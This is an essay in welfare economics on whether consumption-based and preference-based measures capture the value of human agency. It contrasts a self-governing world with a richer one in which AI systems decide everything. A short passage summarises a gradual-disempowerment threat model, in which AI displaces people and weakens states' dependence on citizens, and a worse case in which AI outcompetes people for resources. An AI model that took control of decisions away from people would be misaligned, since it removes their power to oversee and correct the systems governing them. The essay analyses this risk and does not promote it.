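# Does the value of human agency already show up in people's preferences?

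## What economists measure and what is meant by agency

Welfare economists compare states of society by how well off people are in them. In applied work, they very often measure how well off a person is by consumption, the goods and services that person uses in a year. Critics have long objected that consumption leaves out things people care about, including agency, which is people's power to decide, alone and together, what happens to them and their society. Many economists reply that agency needs no special treatment, because people who care about it will show this in their preferences. Whether they are right matters more than it used to, since advanced AI could make people much richer while taking most decisions out of their hands.

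### Two worlds and one formula

A hypothetical example shows the problem. In world A, every person consumes 100 units a year and people control their institutions. They vote governments out, run firms and associations, and change the rules they live under. In world B, every person consumes 300 units a year and nobody goes hungry, but AI systems or a small group of people decide everything.

A common formula sets utility, the economist's number for how well off a person is, equal to the natural logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. World A scores ln 100, or about 4.61 per person, and world B scores ln 300, or about 5.70. Any formula in which utility rises with consumption would also put B first. Inequality doesn't affect the ranking, because everyone within each world consumes the same amount. B ranks first because the formula leaves out control. An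 economist who used it would give B the same score as a world in which people consumed 300 and also kept their institutions.

Economists use measures of this kind in serious work on AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models society as one representative person who divides an income between consumption c and spending x on making advanced AI less dangerous. This person chooses x to maximise

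u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · V

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption today, δ(x) is the probability that AI kills everyone at the end of the period, and V is the discounted utility of consumption in all later periods if it does not. More spending lowers δ. So only consumption and being alive to consume count in the model.

Jones values survival by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to keep or gain something. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than GDP per head (about $85,000). In the baseline case, the extinction risk is 1 percent over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on the problem, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

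In the model, world B adds nothing to δ because everyone survives, and it raises V because consumption triples. The representative person would therefore pay something to bring B about and nothing to prevent it. Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves, but in the model a loss of power does harm only if it ends in death. That is a reasonable choice for a paper about extinction, and it misleads only readers who take the model's welfare number for a full account of what people could lose. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to world B. Their best scenario is a takeover by an AI whose goals match human flourishing, and they also score it by the utility of consumption.

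### How a rich society could lose control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason to take World B seriously. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coup or machine revolt, because AI systems become the more competitive choice for one job after another.

One of their mechanisms involves taxes. A modern state depends on its citizens to earn the income it taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, which gives it a self-interested reason to educate them and extend political rights to them. If AI does most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits, and that reason weakens. Elections could continue, but citizens who went on strike or withheld their taxes would no longer deprive the government of much.

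Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the milder outcome, in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms, perhaps through capital ownership or a universal basic income, while they lose influence over what the economy does. Such an economy might be thriving by traditional statistics, but they consider the outcome an enormous loss even if living standards never fall. World B is the extreme case of this outcome.

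It might not be stable. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. They argue from history, in which states that needed their citizens gave them more of a voice, and extrapolate to an economy nobody has yet seen. Their argument is better evidence that something like B could happen than that it will.

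### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Someone who thinks B should not win has to say what is wrong with the score, and there is more than one candidate.

Economists usually combine individual scores with a social welfare function, which turns everyone's welfare into one number for society. The simplest such function adds the scores up; others give extra weight to the worst off. This practice rests on welfarism, the view that one should rank social states only by how well off individuals are in them. Welfarism does not specify what makes someone well off. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) remarks that "You could be well off, without being well", and finds three definitions of utility in use: pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, and choice.

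Preference satisfaction is the definition of welfare that matters most for the dispute over agency. It holds that people are better off when more of what they prefer comes about. Consumption is then only a proxy for welfare, which works tolerably well when the states being compared differ mainly in what people can buy, but badly when they differ in who governs. A welfarist who accepts preference satisfaction therefore has no reason to defend the score of 5.70 against 4.61. If people prefer having control, control belongs in their utility along with consumption.

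We can use willingness to pay to see roughly when this would reverse the ranking. A resident of B has 300 units without control, and A offers 100 with control, so she prefers A if she would give up more than 200 units to live under A's institutions. If she would give up as much as 220, for example, she would take 80 with control over 300 without it, so she prefers A's 100. If she would give up no more than 150, she prefers B.

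A third kind of measure adds a separate agency term to social welfare. This term gives control more weight than people themselves give it. The three measures differ as follows.

| Measure | If everyone prefers A to B | If everyone prefers B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption only | B ranks first | B ranks first |
| Everything people prefer | A ranks first | B ranks first |
| Preferences plus a separate agency term | A ranks first | A or B, depending on the size of the term |

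Much of the intuitive force of the two-worlds example counts against the consumption-only measure. If that measure ignores something people want, that is a reason to count what they want, but not yet a reason to add a separate agency term. Only the case in which people would willingly choose B distinguishes a full preference measure from one with an agency term, and intuitions about that case are much less settled.

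### Well-being, agency and control

The idea that agency might deserve separate attention owes much to Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, which he published the following year as the article *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen 1985). Sen looks at persons from two perspectives. Well-being concerns how a person's own life is going, while agency concerns the person as someone who has goals and acts on them. He writes that neither perspective "can subsume the other".

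Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, explains the distinction. A person's success as an agent is her success in pursuing all her considered goals, whatever they are. These may include being well nourished, but also protecting the environment or even the downfall of her enemies. A woman who wears herself out protecting a forest may succeed as an agent and be worse off for it. A person can also be well off but have little agency. Keleher describes a woman who has a nice house, plenty to eat and good clothes, but who may not be free to choose how she dresses or to invite anyone to a meal, and who may lose access to all of it when her husband dies. She can use these resources but doesn't control them, and everyone in World B is in the same position.

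Still, more control does not always mean more agency worth having. Keleher points out that nobody's life would improve if they had to choose the van and airport for each of their letters. Sen's notion of "effective freedom" covers such cases, in which other people have control but do what a person would have chosen, because she would have chosen it. Keleher's example is carrying out a dead man's will. World B would preserve a good deal of effective freedom if its AI systems followed people's wishes because those were people's wishes, but none if the systems gave people what they wanted by coincidence or for some purpose of their own. Even in the first case, people would lack the power to decide. In the comparison of A and B, "agency" means that power, and "control" means its measurable side.

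The power also has to be real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes someone who has a full legal right to vote but whose nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away, with no way to get there. Similarly, a version of B that kept its parliament and ballot papers would still count as B if no decisions depended on them.

### Control for its results and control for itself

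People might want control for what it gets them, or because they value having it. Economists have mostly studied the first reason, and Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, shows that this focus is built into standard theory. His example is a consumer's budget set, meaning all the combinations of goods she can afford. If every combination were removed except the one she would have picked anyway, in standard theory she would be exactly as well off as before, because economists value the set by the option she chooses from it. Someone who values choosing itself would say that she has lost something. Sen finds the same split among defenders of freedom. Milton Friedman defended it mainly because it is productive, whereas James Buchanan held that democratic procedures have no general defence in terms of their results.

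The split matters for the two worlds because a consumption formula can account for some of the results of control. Suppose there is a probability p that the rulers of B will cut everyone's ration from 300 to 10, and that people in B could do nothing about it. Expected utility in B is then (1 − p) · ln 300 + p · ln 10. It falls below A's ln 100 once p passes ln 3 / ln 30, or about 32 percent, and above that figure A is better on consumption alone. In the same way, a loss of control that might end in extinction would enter Jones's model through δ. But anyone who would still prefer A if B were perfectly safe and reliably generous values control for itself, and no such adjustment can capture that preference.

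Sen warns against confusing three things: how much freedom a person has, how much it contributes to her well-being, and how much it should count in judging what is good for society. It is clear how much control people have in the two worlds. The dispute is over whether knowing how much that control contributes to their own well-being, as measured by their preferences, is enough to determine how much it should count in judging what is good for society.

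Welfarists reply that people's preferences already reflect the value of agency. If people value control, for its results or for itself, they will favour A to the extent that they care about control, and a measure that covers all their preferences will include this. A separate term for agency would then either count the same concern twice or override the preferences of people who do not share it.

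There are three objections to the assumption that preferences can measure the value of agency. The first is that people adapt to powerlessness and stop wanting control they cannot have. The second is that AI systems may change what people want. The third is that people born after value lock-in, when a society's governing values have become impossible or very hard to change, would form their preferences under those values.

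## How a preference for control enters the welfare measure

Welfarists worked out the best-known version of this reply in a dispute about fairness. Many lawyers and philosophers believe that wrongdoers should pay for the harm they cause, or that criminals should get the punishment they deserve, even when some other rule would leave people better off. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Fairness versus Welfare*, argued that legal policies should be judged only by their effects on people's welfare, with no independent weight given to fairness. The article became a book in 2002, and Kaplow and Shavell (2003) answered three of the book's critics in a shorter essay with the same main title.

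### From a taste for fairness to a taste for control

Kaplow and Shavell accept that people care about fairness, and they count this as a taste. Their notion of well-being covers consumption, aesthetic fulfilment, feelings for other people and anything else a person values. One person may feel better for knowing that a vicious criminal got what he deserved, much as another enjoys art, nature or fine wine. The weight this taste gets depends on how much people actually care, which an analyst has to find out empirically, and they may not care at all.

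An analyst who instead treats fairness as a principle may rank one policy above another for being fairer, even if nobody is better off under it. Kaplow and Shavell object that welfarism gets its moral force from what matters to individuals, and that an analyst's own view of what other people should value has no place in it.

They did not write about control over institutions or about AI, so applying their argument to worlds A and B extends it, though only slightly. Their examples of fairness notions include the right to a day in court, and people who want a hearing want some say in what happens to them. Many people similarly like living under institutions they can change. If well-being covers everything people value, this preference is part of their well-being and counts for as much as they care about it, which economists can try to find out. Once economists have given it that weight, the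 fact that people value control is no reason to add more.

In the 2001 article, Kaplow and Shavell conjecture that fairness appeals to people for several reasons: those who believe in it behave better toward others, it often serves as a rough guide to other goals, and some people simply have a taste for it. Control similarly appeals to people both for its useful results and for its own sake. An economist can count the useful results through consumption and risk, as in the earlier case of rulers who might cut everyone's ration. Only the liking for control itself needs a new term in the welfare measure.

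### The formula with control in it

In the example of the two worlds, that term goes into each person's utility:

u = ln c + βa

Here c is consumption, and a is 1 if people have control and 0 if they don't. The weight β is how much a person values control relative to consumption in their own preferences. Tripling consumption adds ln 3, or about 1.10, so people with a β above that prefer world A and people with a lower β prefer world B.

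| Weight on control (β) | Utility in world A | Utility in world B | World people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 5.70 | B |
| 0.3 | 4.91 | 5.70 | B |
| 1.5 | 6.11 | 5.70 | A |

The values of β are invented, and the argument so far doesn't show which is closer to the truth. But at β = 1.5, a welfarist ranks A first because its residents are better off, even though each consumes only a third as much.

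The formula also gives the consumption that would make up for losing control. At β = 1.5, a world without control would have to offer a consumption c with ln c = ln 100 + 1.5, so c = 100 × e^1.5, or about 448 units. World B offers only 300. If its rulers raised consumption to 500, the same people would prefer B.

Two of the formula's assumptions are questionable. It gives control the same utility at every level of consumption, so a person with 10 units would want about 45 to give up control, the same multiple as a person with 100. Someone close to starvation might accept much less. It also treats control as something people either have or lack, but real institutions leave people with a lot of control in some matters and almost none in others. An economist could relax both assumptions and still include control in utility with the weight people give it.

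People will also differ in how much they care about control. Suppose half the population has a β of 1.5 and the other half a β of 0.3. Everyone lives under the same institutions, so the two groups can't each have the world they want. Those who care a lot are better off by 0.40 in world A than in world B, and the others are worse off by 0.80. A social welfare function that adds up utilities therefore ranks B first, although half the population would rather live in A. For a welfarist this is the correct result, just as it would be if the two halves disagreed about parks or opera houses.

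### Counting control twice

An economist who knows that β is 1.5 for everyone might take this as a measure of how much control matters and add a separate agency term of another 1.5 to the social measure. Control then has a weight of 3. If the rulers of B raised consumption to 1,000, everyone would prefer to live there, because their utility would be ln 1,000, or 6.91, compared with 6.11 in A. But the economist's measure gives A a score of 7.61 and still ranks it first. By that measure, people would need about 2,009 units of consumption to make up for losing control, although they themselves would accept 448. Her only reason for adding the second 1.5 was that people care about control, which the first 1.5 already included.

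This objection does not apply to someone who thinks that control has value whether or not anybody wants it. Her term stands for something outside people's preferences, so she counts nothing twice. Kaplow and Shavell have other arguments against principles of this kind. They prove that giving any weight to such a principle will sometimes mean favouring a policy that makes everyone worse off. They also argue that defenders of these principles rarely give a reason for them. In the literature on retribution from Aristotle onward, they found appeals to restoring a moral balance in the world, which they regard as little more than a metaphor.

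They also offer an explanation of why the principles seem right anyway. People learn social norms, such as keeping promises, as they grow up, and are perhaps partly born with them. The norms are useful because they curb opportunism. Analysts grew up with them too, and are drawn to them when assessing policy. But if the norms exist because they make people better off, it would be a mistake to follow them when doing so makes people worse off.

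Self-government fits this story fairly well. Peoples who resent being ruled are harder to exploit, so it's unsurprising that societies teach their members to resent it. An economist's certainty that control matters in itself may be an effect of that teaching. But this only explains where the conviction came from, and people can come to believe true things because those beliefs are useful. The conviction that only well-being matters also has an origin, so the explanation weakens bare intuition as evidence for either view.

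### What economists could include and what they do include

So far the reply concerns what a welfare measure can contain. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) reviews how economists specify social welfare when they study policy, and finds a wide gap between what their measures could contain and what they do contain.

Manski argues that a person's welfare can, in principle, reflect any preference about the state of society. People may care how income is spread across the population, whether a tax treats equals equally, or whether courts follow due process. Welfare economics doesn't require them to care only about their own circumstances, and Manski is puzzled that Sen considers welfarism so restrictive. His argument strongly supports the reply, and it comes from an economist who is quite critical of his colleagues.

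In practice, economists usually assume that people care only about their own outcomes. Macroeconomists typically work with a representative person like the one in Jones's model, whose utility depends on the consumption of a single imaginary good. Some now model many different households but mostly keep the same kind of utility function. In the theory of income taxation that James Mirrlees founded in 1971, people care about consumption and leisure and differ only in how much they can earn. Economists who use DICE, a model of climate and the economy, compare policies by the discounted value of world output. Manski finds a few exceptions, such as tax models in which people also care about their position relative to others.

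A model that leaves out control is the formula above with β set to 0, so it assumes that people place no value on control. Such a model ranks the two worlds wrongly if β is really 1.5, and correctly, but only by luck, if β is 0.3. The same goes for Jones's model of extinction risk. If its utility function included a β of 1.5, a move to world B would lower the value of the future, and his representative person would pay something to prevent it.

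Some of the narrowness is deliberate. Manski cites the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who says it is standard to leave out altruism and jealousy so that people's shares do not depend on how many others wish them well or ill. Manski takes this to be about keeping the analysis simple, but it sounds more like a moral reason. If so, better data would not persuade these economists to include those feelings.

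Health economists have gone further towards measuring what people want. They ask survey respondents to choose between hypothetical states of health, and use the answers to build a scale on which death is 0 and perfect health is 1. NICE, the British body that advises on which treatments the National Health Service should pay for, uses average valuations of this kind. Manski doubts several of the assumptions behind the scale but admires the attempt. Economists could in principle value degrees of control in a similar way.

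Economists would probably find it harder to value control than leisure, because people make some choice about work most days but seldom get to choose how much control to have. Labour economists have long used data on how much people work to study how they trade consumption against leisure, and Manski still concludes that nobody knows these preferences well enough to evaluate income tax policies credibly.

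Manski also mentions preferences about how society should combine its members' preferences, which come very close to a preference for control. He suggests that economists could ask people about these preferences and that a planner could take the answers into account. But people would disagree, and the planner would need a rule for settling the disagreement. He concludes that welfare economics probably cannot derive everything from people's preferences. This limit matters more for control than for most other things people want. A resident of A may want no planner to settle such questions for her, but the planner can only enter this wish in the calculation along with everything else.

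Welfarists who make the reply are therefore defending welfarism, and not the models in which only consumption counts.

### Tastes, judgements and commitments

Adding β to the models wouldn't settle what goes into it. People want control for different reasons. One resident of B may hate having no say over her own work. Another may be content with her own life but want her neighbours to be able to vote their rulers out. A third may have no strong feelings about any of this but think that machines have no right to rule people. All of them would vote for A, but it's not obvious that all of them would be better off there.

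Kornhauser (2003), in *Preference, Well-Being, and Morality in Social Decisions*, objects to what he calls the "strategy of incorporation", in which welfarists include every concern that motivates a person in her preference ordering, even her concerns about rights and justice. He argues that this ignores the difference between preferences and judgements, which can be mistaken, and that welfarists should not add up these extended preferences. Kaplow and Shavell illustrate his point with someone who chooses vanilla over chocolate. She can be wrong if she chooses it because she thinks it is healthier, but not if she just likes it better.

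Many reasons for preferring A are judgements in this sense. People may think that B's rulers will eventually abuse their position, or that self-government is a right. It seems odd to add up such views as if they were quantities. If sixty people think that a bridge is safe and forty think it isn't, an engineer inspects the bridge rather than weighing the strength of their convictions.

Kaplow and Shavell reply that analysts should give weight only to well-being, however it is defined. They did not expect a broad definition to remove the conflict between fairness and welfare, which is why they wrote a book arguing for their thesis. They also deny that they treat all preferences alike. After a terrible crime, many people may want a mob to lynch the suspect, then bitterly regret it once they have calmed down. Kaplow and Shavell say an analyst should be willing to question such a wish.

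Their most revealing answer, in a footnote, is that if a person really cares about fairness, some desire must lie behind it. She might feel guilty if she thought she was supporting an unfair institution. Without such a desire, her view is "an opinion on policy or ethics" and no part of her well-being. They add that moral mistakes differ from mistakes about health. A man who eats poison by accident suffers even if he never learns why, but one who feels good because he wrongly thinks he has done the right thing goes on feeling good unless someone explains his error. So analysts weighing a taste for fairness should consider the tastes people have, not those they would have if they reflected more.

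This fits awkwardly with their remarks about the lynch mob, whose members also need to reflect more. The two are compatible if analysts should correct a preference when, and only when, people would otherwise feel worse later. But then well-being depends largely on how people feel, which has a strange consequence for control. If the rulers of B staged convincing elections that changed nothing, people who like having control would feel that they had it. The fake elections would serve them as well as real ones if their taste for control is a matter of feeling. But if they are better off only when they actually get what they prefer, they would be worse off than they thought, because they wanted to decide and didn't. Welfarists who want the formula to reflect a real loss of control have to take the second view and define a by who decides rather than by who believes they decide.

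Kaplow and Shavell's answer to Kornhauser also removes part of β. The resident who has no strong feelings but thinks machines have no right to rule now contributes nothing to it, even though she would vote for A and might give up a lot to get it.

Sen drew a similar distinction in *Rational Fools* (1977). Sobel (1998) explains in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* that a person who acts from sympathy feels hurt by what hurts others, while a person who acts from commitment feels no worse herself but thinks something is wrong and is ready to act against it. When the wrong ends, the sympathetic person is better off, but the committed person may not be. Someone who campaigns for other people's right to govern themselves could be acting from either motive. Sobel accepts the distinction but finds it harder to draw than Sen suggests, because feeling pain at someone else's pain is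 often already a moral response.

### If every preference counts

Sobel uses cases like these to pose a dilemma for anyone who defines well-being by preferences and wants morality to promote it. Either all of a person's preferences count towards her well-being, or only some do.

If all of a person's preferences count toward her well-being, she can't knowingly sacrifice it, because whatever she prefers, all things considered, is by definition best for her. Sobel's example is a person who would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest than get an important boost to her career. Under this definition, saving the forest is better for her, although we would ordinarily say she might be sacrificing some of her own well-being. Likewise, a resident of B who preferred to give most of her 300 units to restore elections in a country she will never visit would count as having made herself better off.

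A measure that counts every preference also works against fair-minded people. Sobel takes a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which Desdemona and Iago have to divide a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if Iago's part would otherwise go to waste, but she prefers an even split because she thinks it is fair. Splitting the difference between their preferences gives Iago three quarters and Desdemona one quarter. If Desdemona then adopts this method as her own idea of fairness, she will prefer the quarter, another compromise will leave her with an eighth, and her share will shrink towards nothing. Sobel reports that the economist Kenneth Arrow admitted that this problem bothered him, writing that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable" but that he found it hard to state a coherent position.

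This should worry welfarists more about control than about cake, because some of the control people want is control over others. The formula leaves this out because a is either 1 for everyone or 0 for everyone. In a richer model, one group might want to make all of society's decisions, while another group of the same size wants the two groups to share them equally. An economist who averages the two groups' preferences will recommend giving three quarters of the power to the group that wants to dominate.

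Sobel and Manski disagree about whether personal welfare should include moral convictions. Manski would include them and combine them through the social welfare function. Sobel thinks this turns acting on principle into one more personal inclination and leaves no room for the moral concern that leads people to take up welfare economics.

### If some preferences do not count

Most philosophers who define well-being by preferences exclude some preferences from the definition. Moral preferences are the obvious ones to exclude, but Sobel thinks that excluding them is not enough. People care about their country, religion, team or university department beyond any benefit to themselves, and this concern is neither impartial enough to be moral nor personal enough to be part of their own well-being.

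The most developed test Sobel finds comes from the philosopher Mark Overvold, who would count a desire toward a person's welfare only if its fulfilment logically requires that the person exist at the time. This includes a wish to be there to see one's spouse happy, but not a wish that one's spouse be happy. Sobel finds cases that the test gets wrong. It includes a wish to keep one's promises, which looks moral rather than self-interested, and excludes a wish that one's estate be well managed after one's death, which may well bear on how one's life goes.

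A preference for individual control, such as a wish to choose one's own work, easily passes the test because it is about oneself. Collective control is much harder to classify. In a country of fifty million voters, a single vote almost never decides anything. Someone who values living in a country that governs itself may enjoy taking part, but much of what she values is a fact about the country. To find the part that belongs to her own well-being, an economist following Overvold would have to ask how much more she values taking part in her country's self-government than having the country govern itself without her, which many people have probably never considered.

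Economists have a different reason for leaving preferences out. Yew-Kwang Ng, in *From preference to happiness* (2003), gives three reasons people's preferences differ from their welfare: they know too little, they are imperfectly rational, or they care about other people's welfare without being any happier for it themselves. Ng would exclude this last concern because it leads to double counting. If control makes Ann better off, and Bob wants Ann to be better off, an economist who adds up their preferences counts Ann's gain once for her and again for him. Ng would still count any pleasure Bob takes in Ann's gain, because that is Bob's own happiness.

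So the charge of double counting that welfarists bring against a separate agency term also applies in part to their own measure, if β includes people's concern for one another. It doesn't apply to someone's wish for others to govern themselves whether or not it makes them better off, because that wish doesn't duplicate anybody's welfare. Ng's remedy is to measure happiness instead of preferences. This avoids the double counting, but control then matters only as far as it makes people happy, and their willingness to give up a lot for it does not by itself prove that it matters.

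Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, relies on preferences but distinguishes informed preferences from actual and spurious ones. In other work he appears to exclude all preferences about other people's lives, whether kind or malicious. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses such filtering as "laundering preferences" and considers political and moral preferences as well as altruistic ones. A wish that people should govern themselves is clearly a political preference, so the more kinds of preference a filter removes, the less of β remains.

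A little filtering can change the result. Suppose everyone's β of 1.5 consists of 1.0 for their own control and 0.5 for other people's. Everyone still prefers A, because people choose according to all of their preferences. But an economist who counts only the 1.0 scores A at 5.61 and B at 5.70, so she ranks B first. She can no longer guarantee that her measure will favour A whenever everyone does, and the reply was persuasive because of that guarantee. She also has to decide which of people's concerns are really about their own lives, although Kaplow and Shavell wanted to keep the analyst's judgement out of such decisions. Their own thesis still holds, because it allows any definition of well-being, but the reply about agency works only if the definition is broad enough to include most of people's reasons for wanting control.

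The double-counting argument also weakens. The economist has removed the concern for control, so a separate term of 0.5 would restore it without counting it twice. The term would raise the weight on control only to the level that people themselves give it.

Sobel suggests another way out, the autonomy principle. An analyst would let each person, once well informed, choose which of her concerns to put forward, knowing how the analyst will combine them with everyone else's. Desdemona could then ask for the whole cake and leave fairness to the method of division. A resident of B could put forward her wish to run her own life, or her wish that her country govern itself, even if self-government would do nothing for her personally. Sobel admits that people might misstate their wishes to get a better result, and he does not claim that what they put forward amounts to their well-being. A welfarist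 who adopted this principle could still say that control needs no more weight than people want it to have, but she would no longer rank societies only by how well off people are.

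## The Pareto argument against a separate agency term

The main argument against giving control a value that doesn't depend on people's preferences is a theorem from Kaplow and Shavell (2001), *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. They prove that any method that scores states of society partly by something other than people's utilities will, in some case, rank one state above another even though everyone prefers the second. This violates the Pareto principle, which holds that one state is socially better than another if everyone is better off in it.

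### The proof

Let x be a complete description of a state of the world, including who consumes what and who governs, and let U₁(x) to Uₙ(x) be the utilities of its n people. A welfarist's score has the form

W(x) = F(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x))

A non-welfarist's score also depends directly on x, for example on whether people have control:

Z(x) = F(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x), x)

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that there is at least one good that everyone always wants more of, so giving each person a little more of it makes everyone better off. The second is that the score is continuous in that good, meaning that a small enough change in the amount changes the score as little as one likes.

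1. If states with the same utilities always had the same score, one could work out the score from utilities alone, and it would be welfarist. So for any non-welfarist score there are two states, s and t, in which each person has the same utility but Z(s) is higher than Z(t).
2. Give everyone in t a little more of the good, and call the result t⁺. Everyone prefers t⁺ to t, and therefore also to s.
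3. Because the score is continuous, the extra amount can be so small that Z(t⁺) is still below Z(s).
4. The score now favours s, although everyone prefers t⁺.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000) compare two legal regimes in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*. Under the first, wrongdoers compensate their victims. Under the second, they pay higher fines instead and social insurance covers the victims, so each person is as well off as under the first. Someone who cares about corrective justice in itself prefers the first regime. If the second also saves a penny per person in administrative costs, everyone is better off under it, but she should still prefer the first because a penny matters very little compared with a major injustice.

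Weymark's *Conundrums for Nonconsequentialists* breaks the theorem into steps and finds that the result depends mostly on the first. For a planner with a consistent ranking, being a welfarist within one society amounts to accepting Pareto indifference, the rule that two states are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. A person who values control in itself rejects that rule, because she thinks a state with control is better than one without it even if people like both equally. The two assumptions connect Pareto indifference to the ordinary Pareto principle, which she may well accept.

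### A planner who overrules everyone

Suppose everyone's weight on control, β, is 0.3, so that everyone prefers world B to world A by about 0.80. A planner thinks they undervalue control and adds a separate term of 1.0 for it. She scores A at 5.91 and B at 5.70, and chooses A.

In the proof, people with a β of 0.3 are indifferent between A and a world without control that offers 100 × e^0.3, or about 135 units. The planner is indifferent only when the world without control offers 100 × e^1.3, or about 367. If it offers an amount between these two, the planner chooses A even though everyone prefers the world without control.

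| Consumption without control | Utility without control | Everyone prefers | Planner ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4.87 | A | A |
| 140 | 4.94 | The world without control | A |
| 300 (world B) | 5.70 | The world without control | A |
| 400 | 5.99 | The world without control | The world without control |

A smaller term narrows the range in which the planner overrules everyone, without eliminating it. With a term of 0.5, she would agree with everyone that B beats A, but she would overrule them if B offered 200 units. With a term of 0.01, she would still overrule them if B offered between 135 and about 136 units. Giving control absolute priority makes the problem worse, because she would then reject B however much consumption it offered and however many people wanted it.

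The two worlds also fit an earlier and simpler argument that doesn't use continuity. In *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (1999) consider cases in which everyone is in the same position, such as drivers who are all equally likely to injure someone or be injured. Suppose everyone's well-being is 90 under strict liability, where injurers always pay, and 88 under a negligence rule, where they pay only if they were at fault. An analyst who gives the negligence rule a bonus of 5 for fairness will choose it, and everyone will be worse off by 2. In such cases, a rule that lowers one person's well-being lowers everyone's, so choosing a rule with lower welfare for any other reason hurts everyone.

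Economists find this damaging partly because nobody gains. Kaplow and Shavell ask to whom a policy is fair if it makes everyone worse off. They add that the question is especially awkward for people who defend fairness on grounds of freedom and autonomy, since everyone would reject the policy if asked. It is even more awkward for the planner, because she overrules what people have all decided in order to protect their power to decide what happens to their society.

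Kaplow and Shavell admit that almost no real policy is worse for everyone. They think the result matters anyway, because a principle that fails in a simple, clear case isn't a safe guide in complicated ones. They also point out that the Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative and the veil of ignorance (what people would choose without knowing their place in society) all test moral principles by imagining people in the same position. A planner who uses any of these tests can't dismiss a case as unrealistic because everyone in it is in the same position.

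She could still accept the conclusion and give up the Pareto principle. If control has value that doesn't depend on what people want, a world can be worse even though everyone in it is better off, and her view already implied the theorem's conclusion. This position is consistent, but she needs a positive reason to believe in that value, and the reason must be strong enough to outweigh everyone's wishes. Her confidence that people undervalue control doesn't provide one.

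### Letting people waive their rights

Chang argues that a planner can give weight to fairness and still keep the Pareto principle. Any plausible moral theory contains several principles and needs a ranking for when they conflict, so a theory of fairness can include the Pareto principle and give it priority. Everyone has a right to the fairest state available, but people can waive that right if they all prefer another state. Fairness then matters only when people disagree, and it always protects somebody who wants the protection.

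For agency, this would mean that people are entitled to govern themselves unless all of them would rather not. When everyone's β is 0.3, Chang's planner chooses B. When half the population has a β of 1.5 and the other half 0.3, the Pareto principle doesn't rank A against B. Adding up utilities still puts B ahead, but only by about 0.20 per person, so a separate term of 0.5 would put A ahead. Half the population would welcome this, so the planner would not be overruling everyone.

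The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule isn't continuous. *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000) gives an even simpler example, a welfarist theory that uses fairness only to break ties. A planner who used control only to break ties would rank A above a world without control if consumption in that world were exactly the amount, about 135 units, that leaves everyone indifferent between the two. If each person in the world without control had a thousandth of a unit more, she would rank that world above A.

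Kaplow and Shavell defend continuity by arguing that without it, a billionth of a cent per person could outweigh any amount of unfairness. They would not take seriously a principle that mattered only in exact ties. They also consider continuity a very weak requirement. Even if a trillion units of fairness were worth one unit of cost, the score would still be continuous and the proof would still work.

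Chang replies that tiny savings outweigh fairness only when everyone agrees to let them, and that when people disagree, fairness outweighs any welfarist concern. This is a good answer to the complaint that his principle has no real weight, because people are almost never unanimous, so his rule nearly always gives fairness a great deal of weight. He expects it to lead in practice to nearly the same choices as a theory that ignores the Pareto principle.

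But the jump is still there, and it can give one person a lot of power. Suppose a million people each have a β of 0.3, and a planner with a separate term of 1.0 regards A as the fairest state. They all prefer B, so the planner chooses B. Then one person comes to care more about control, and her β rises to 1.2. She now prefers A by 0.10, while the other 999,999 still prefer B by 0.80 each. The preference for B is no longer unanimous, so the planner chooses A.

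Kaplow and Shavell made a similar objection using the example of a rich man who can veto a reform that would save everybody else from starvation. Chang answered that no reasonable theory of fairness would entitle him to the status quo, because such a theory would take the starvation into account. That answer works for the rich man but not for the two worlds, where nobody starves and the planner has already counted what people lose by staying in A. She could require the consent of 99 percent instead of everyone, but she would need a reason for that figure, and her choice would still reverse at that threshold.

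Woo (2018) agrees with the critics that continuity is a problematic assumption, and rebuilds the theorem on a weaker one called proximity preservation, which requires that small errors not turn into large ones when a planner assesses society. Measurement error justifies this assumption better than mathematical convenience does. Economists measure consumption and preferences with considerable error, and a planner who follows the tie-breaking rule could reverse her verdict on self-government because of a rounding mistake.

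### What counts as welfarism

In a comment on Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept that it holds for one society in which each person has a given utility function, but object that welfarism usually means more than that. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a social ranking, a welfarist has to use the same rule for every possible set of utility functions. Kaplow and Shavell would need further assumptions to get from the Pareto principle to welfarism in this wider sense.

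Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that this was true but irrelevant. They were arguing against principles such as "the punishment should fit the crime", which tell a single society to consider something other than its members' utilities. A judge who believes in that principle can prefer one penal system to another even if everyone is equally well off under both. They restate the continuity condition but don't defend it further, so their case for it still rests on what they wrote in 2000.

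They are right about the separate agency term. The planner who adds 1.0 for control does so within one society, and she violates welfarism in both the narrow and the wide sense.

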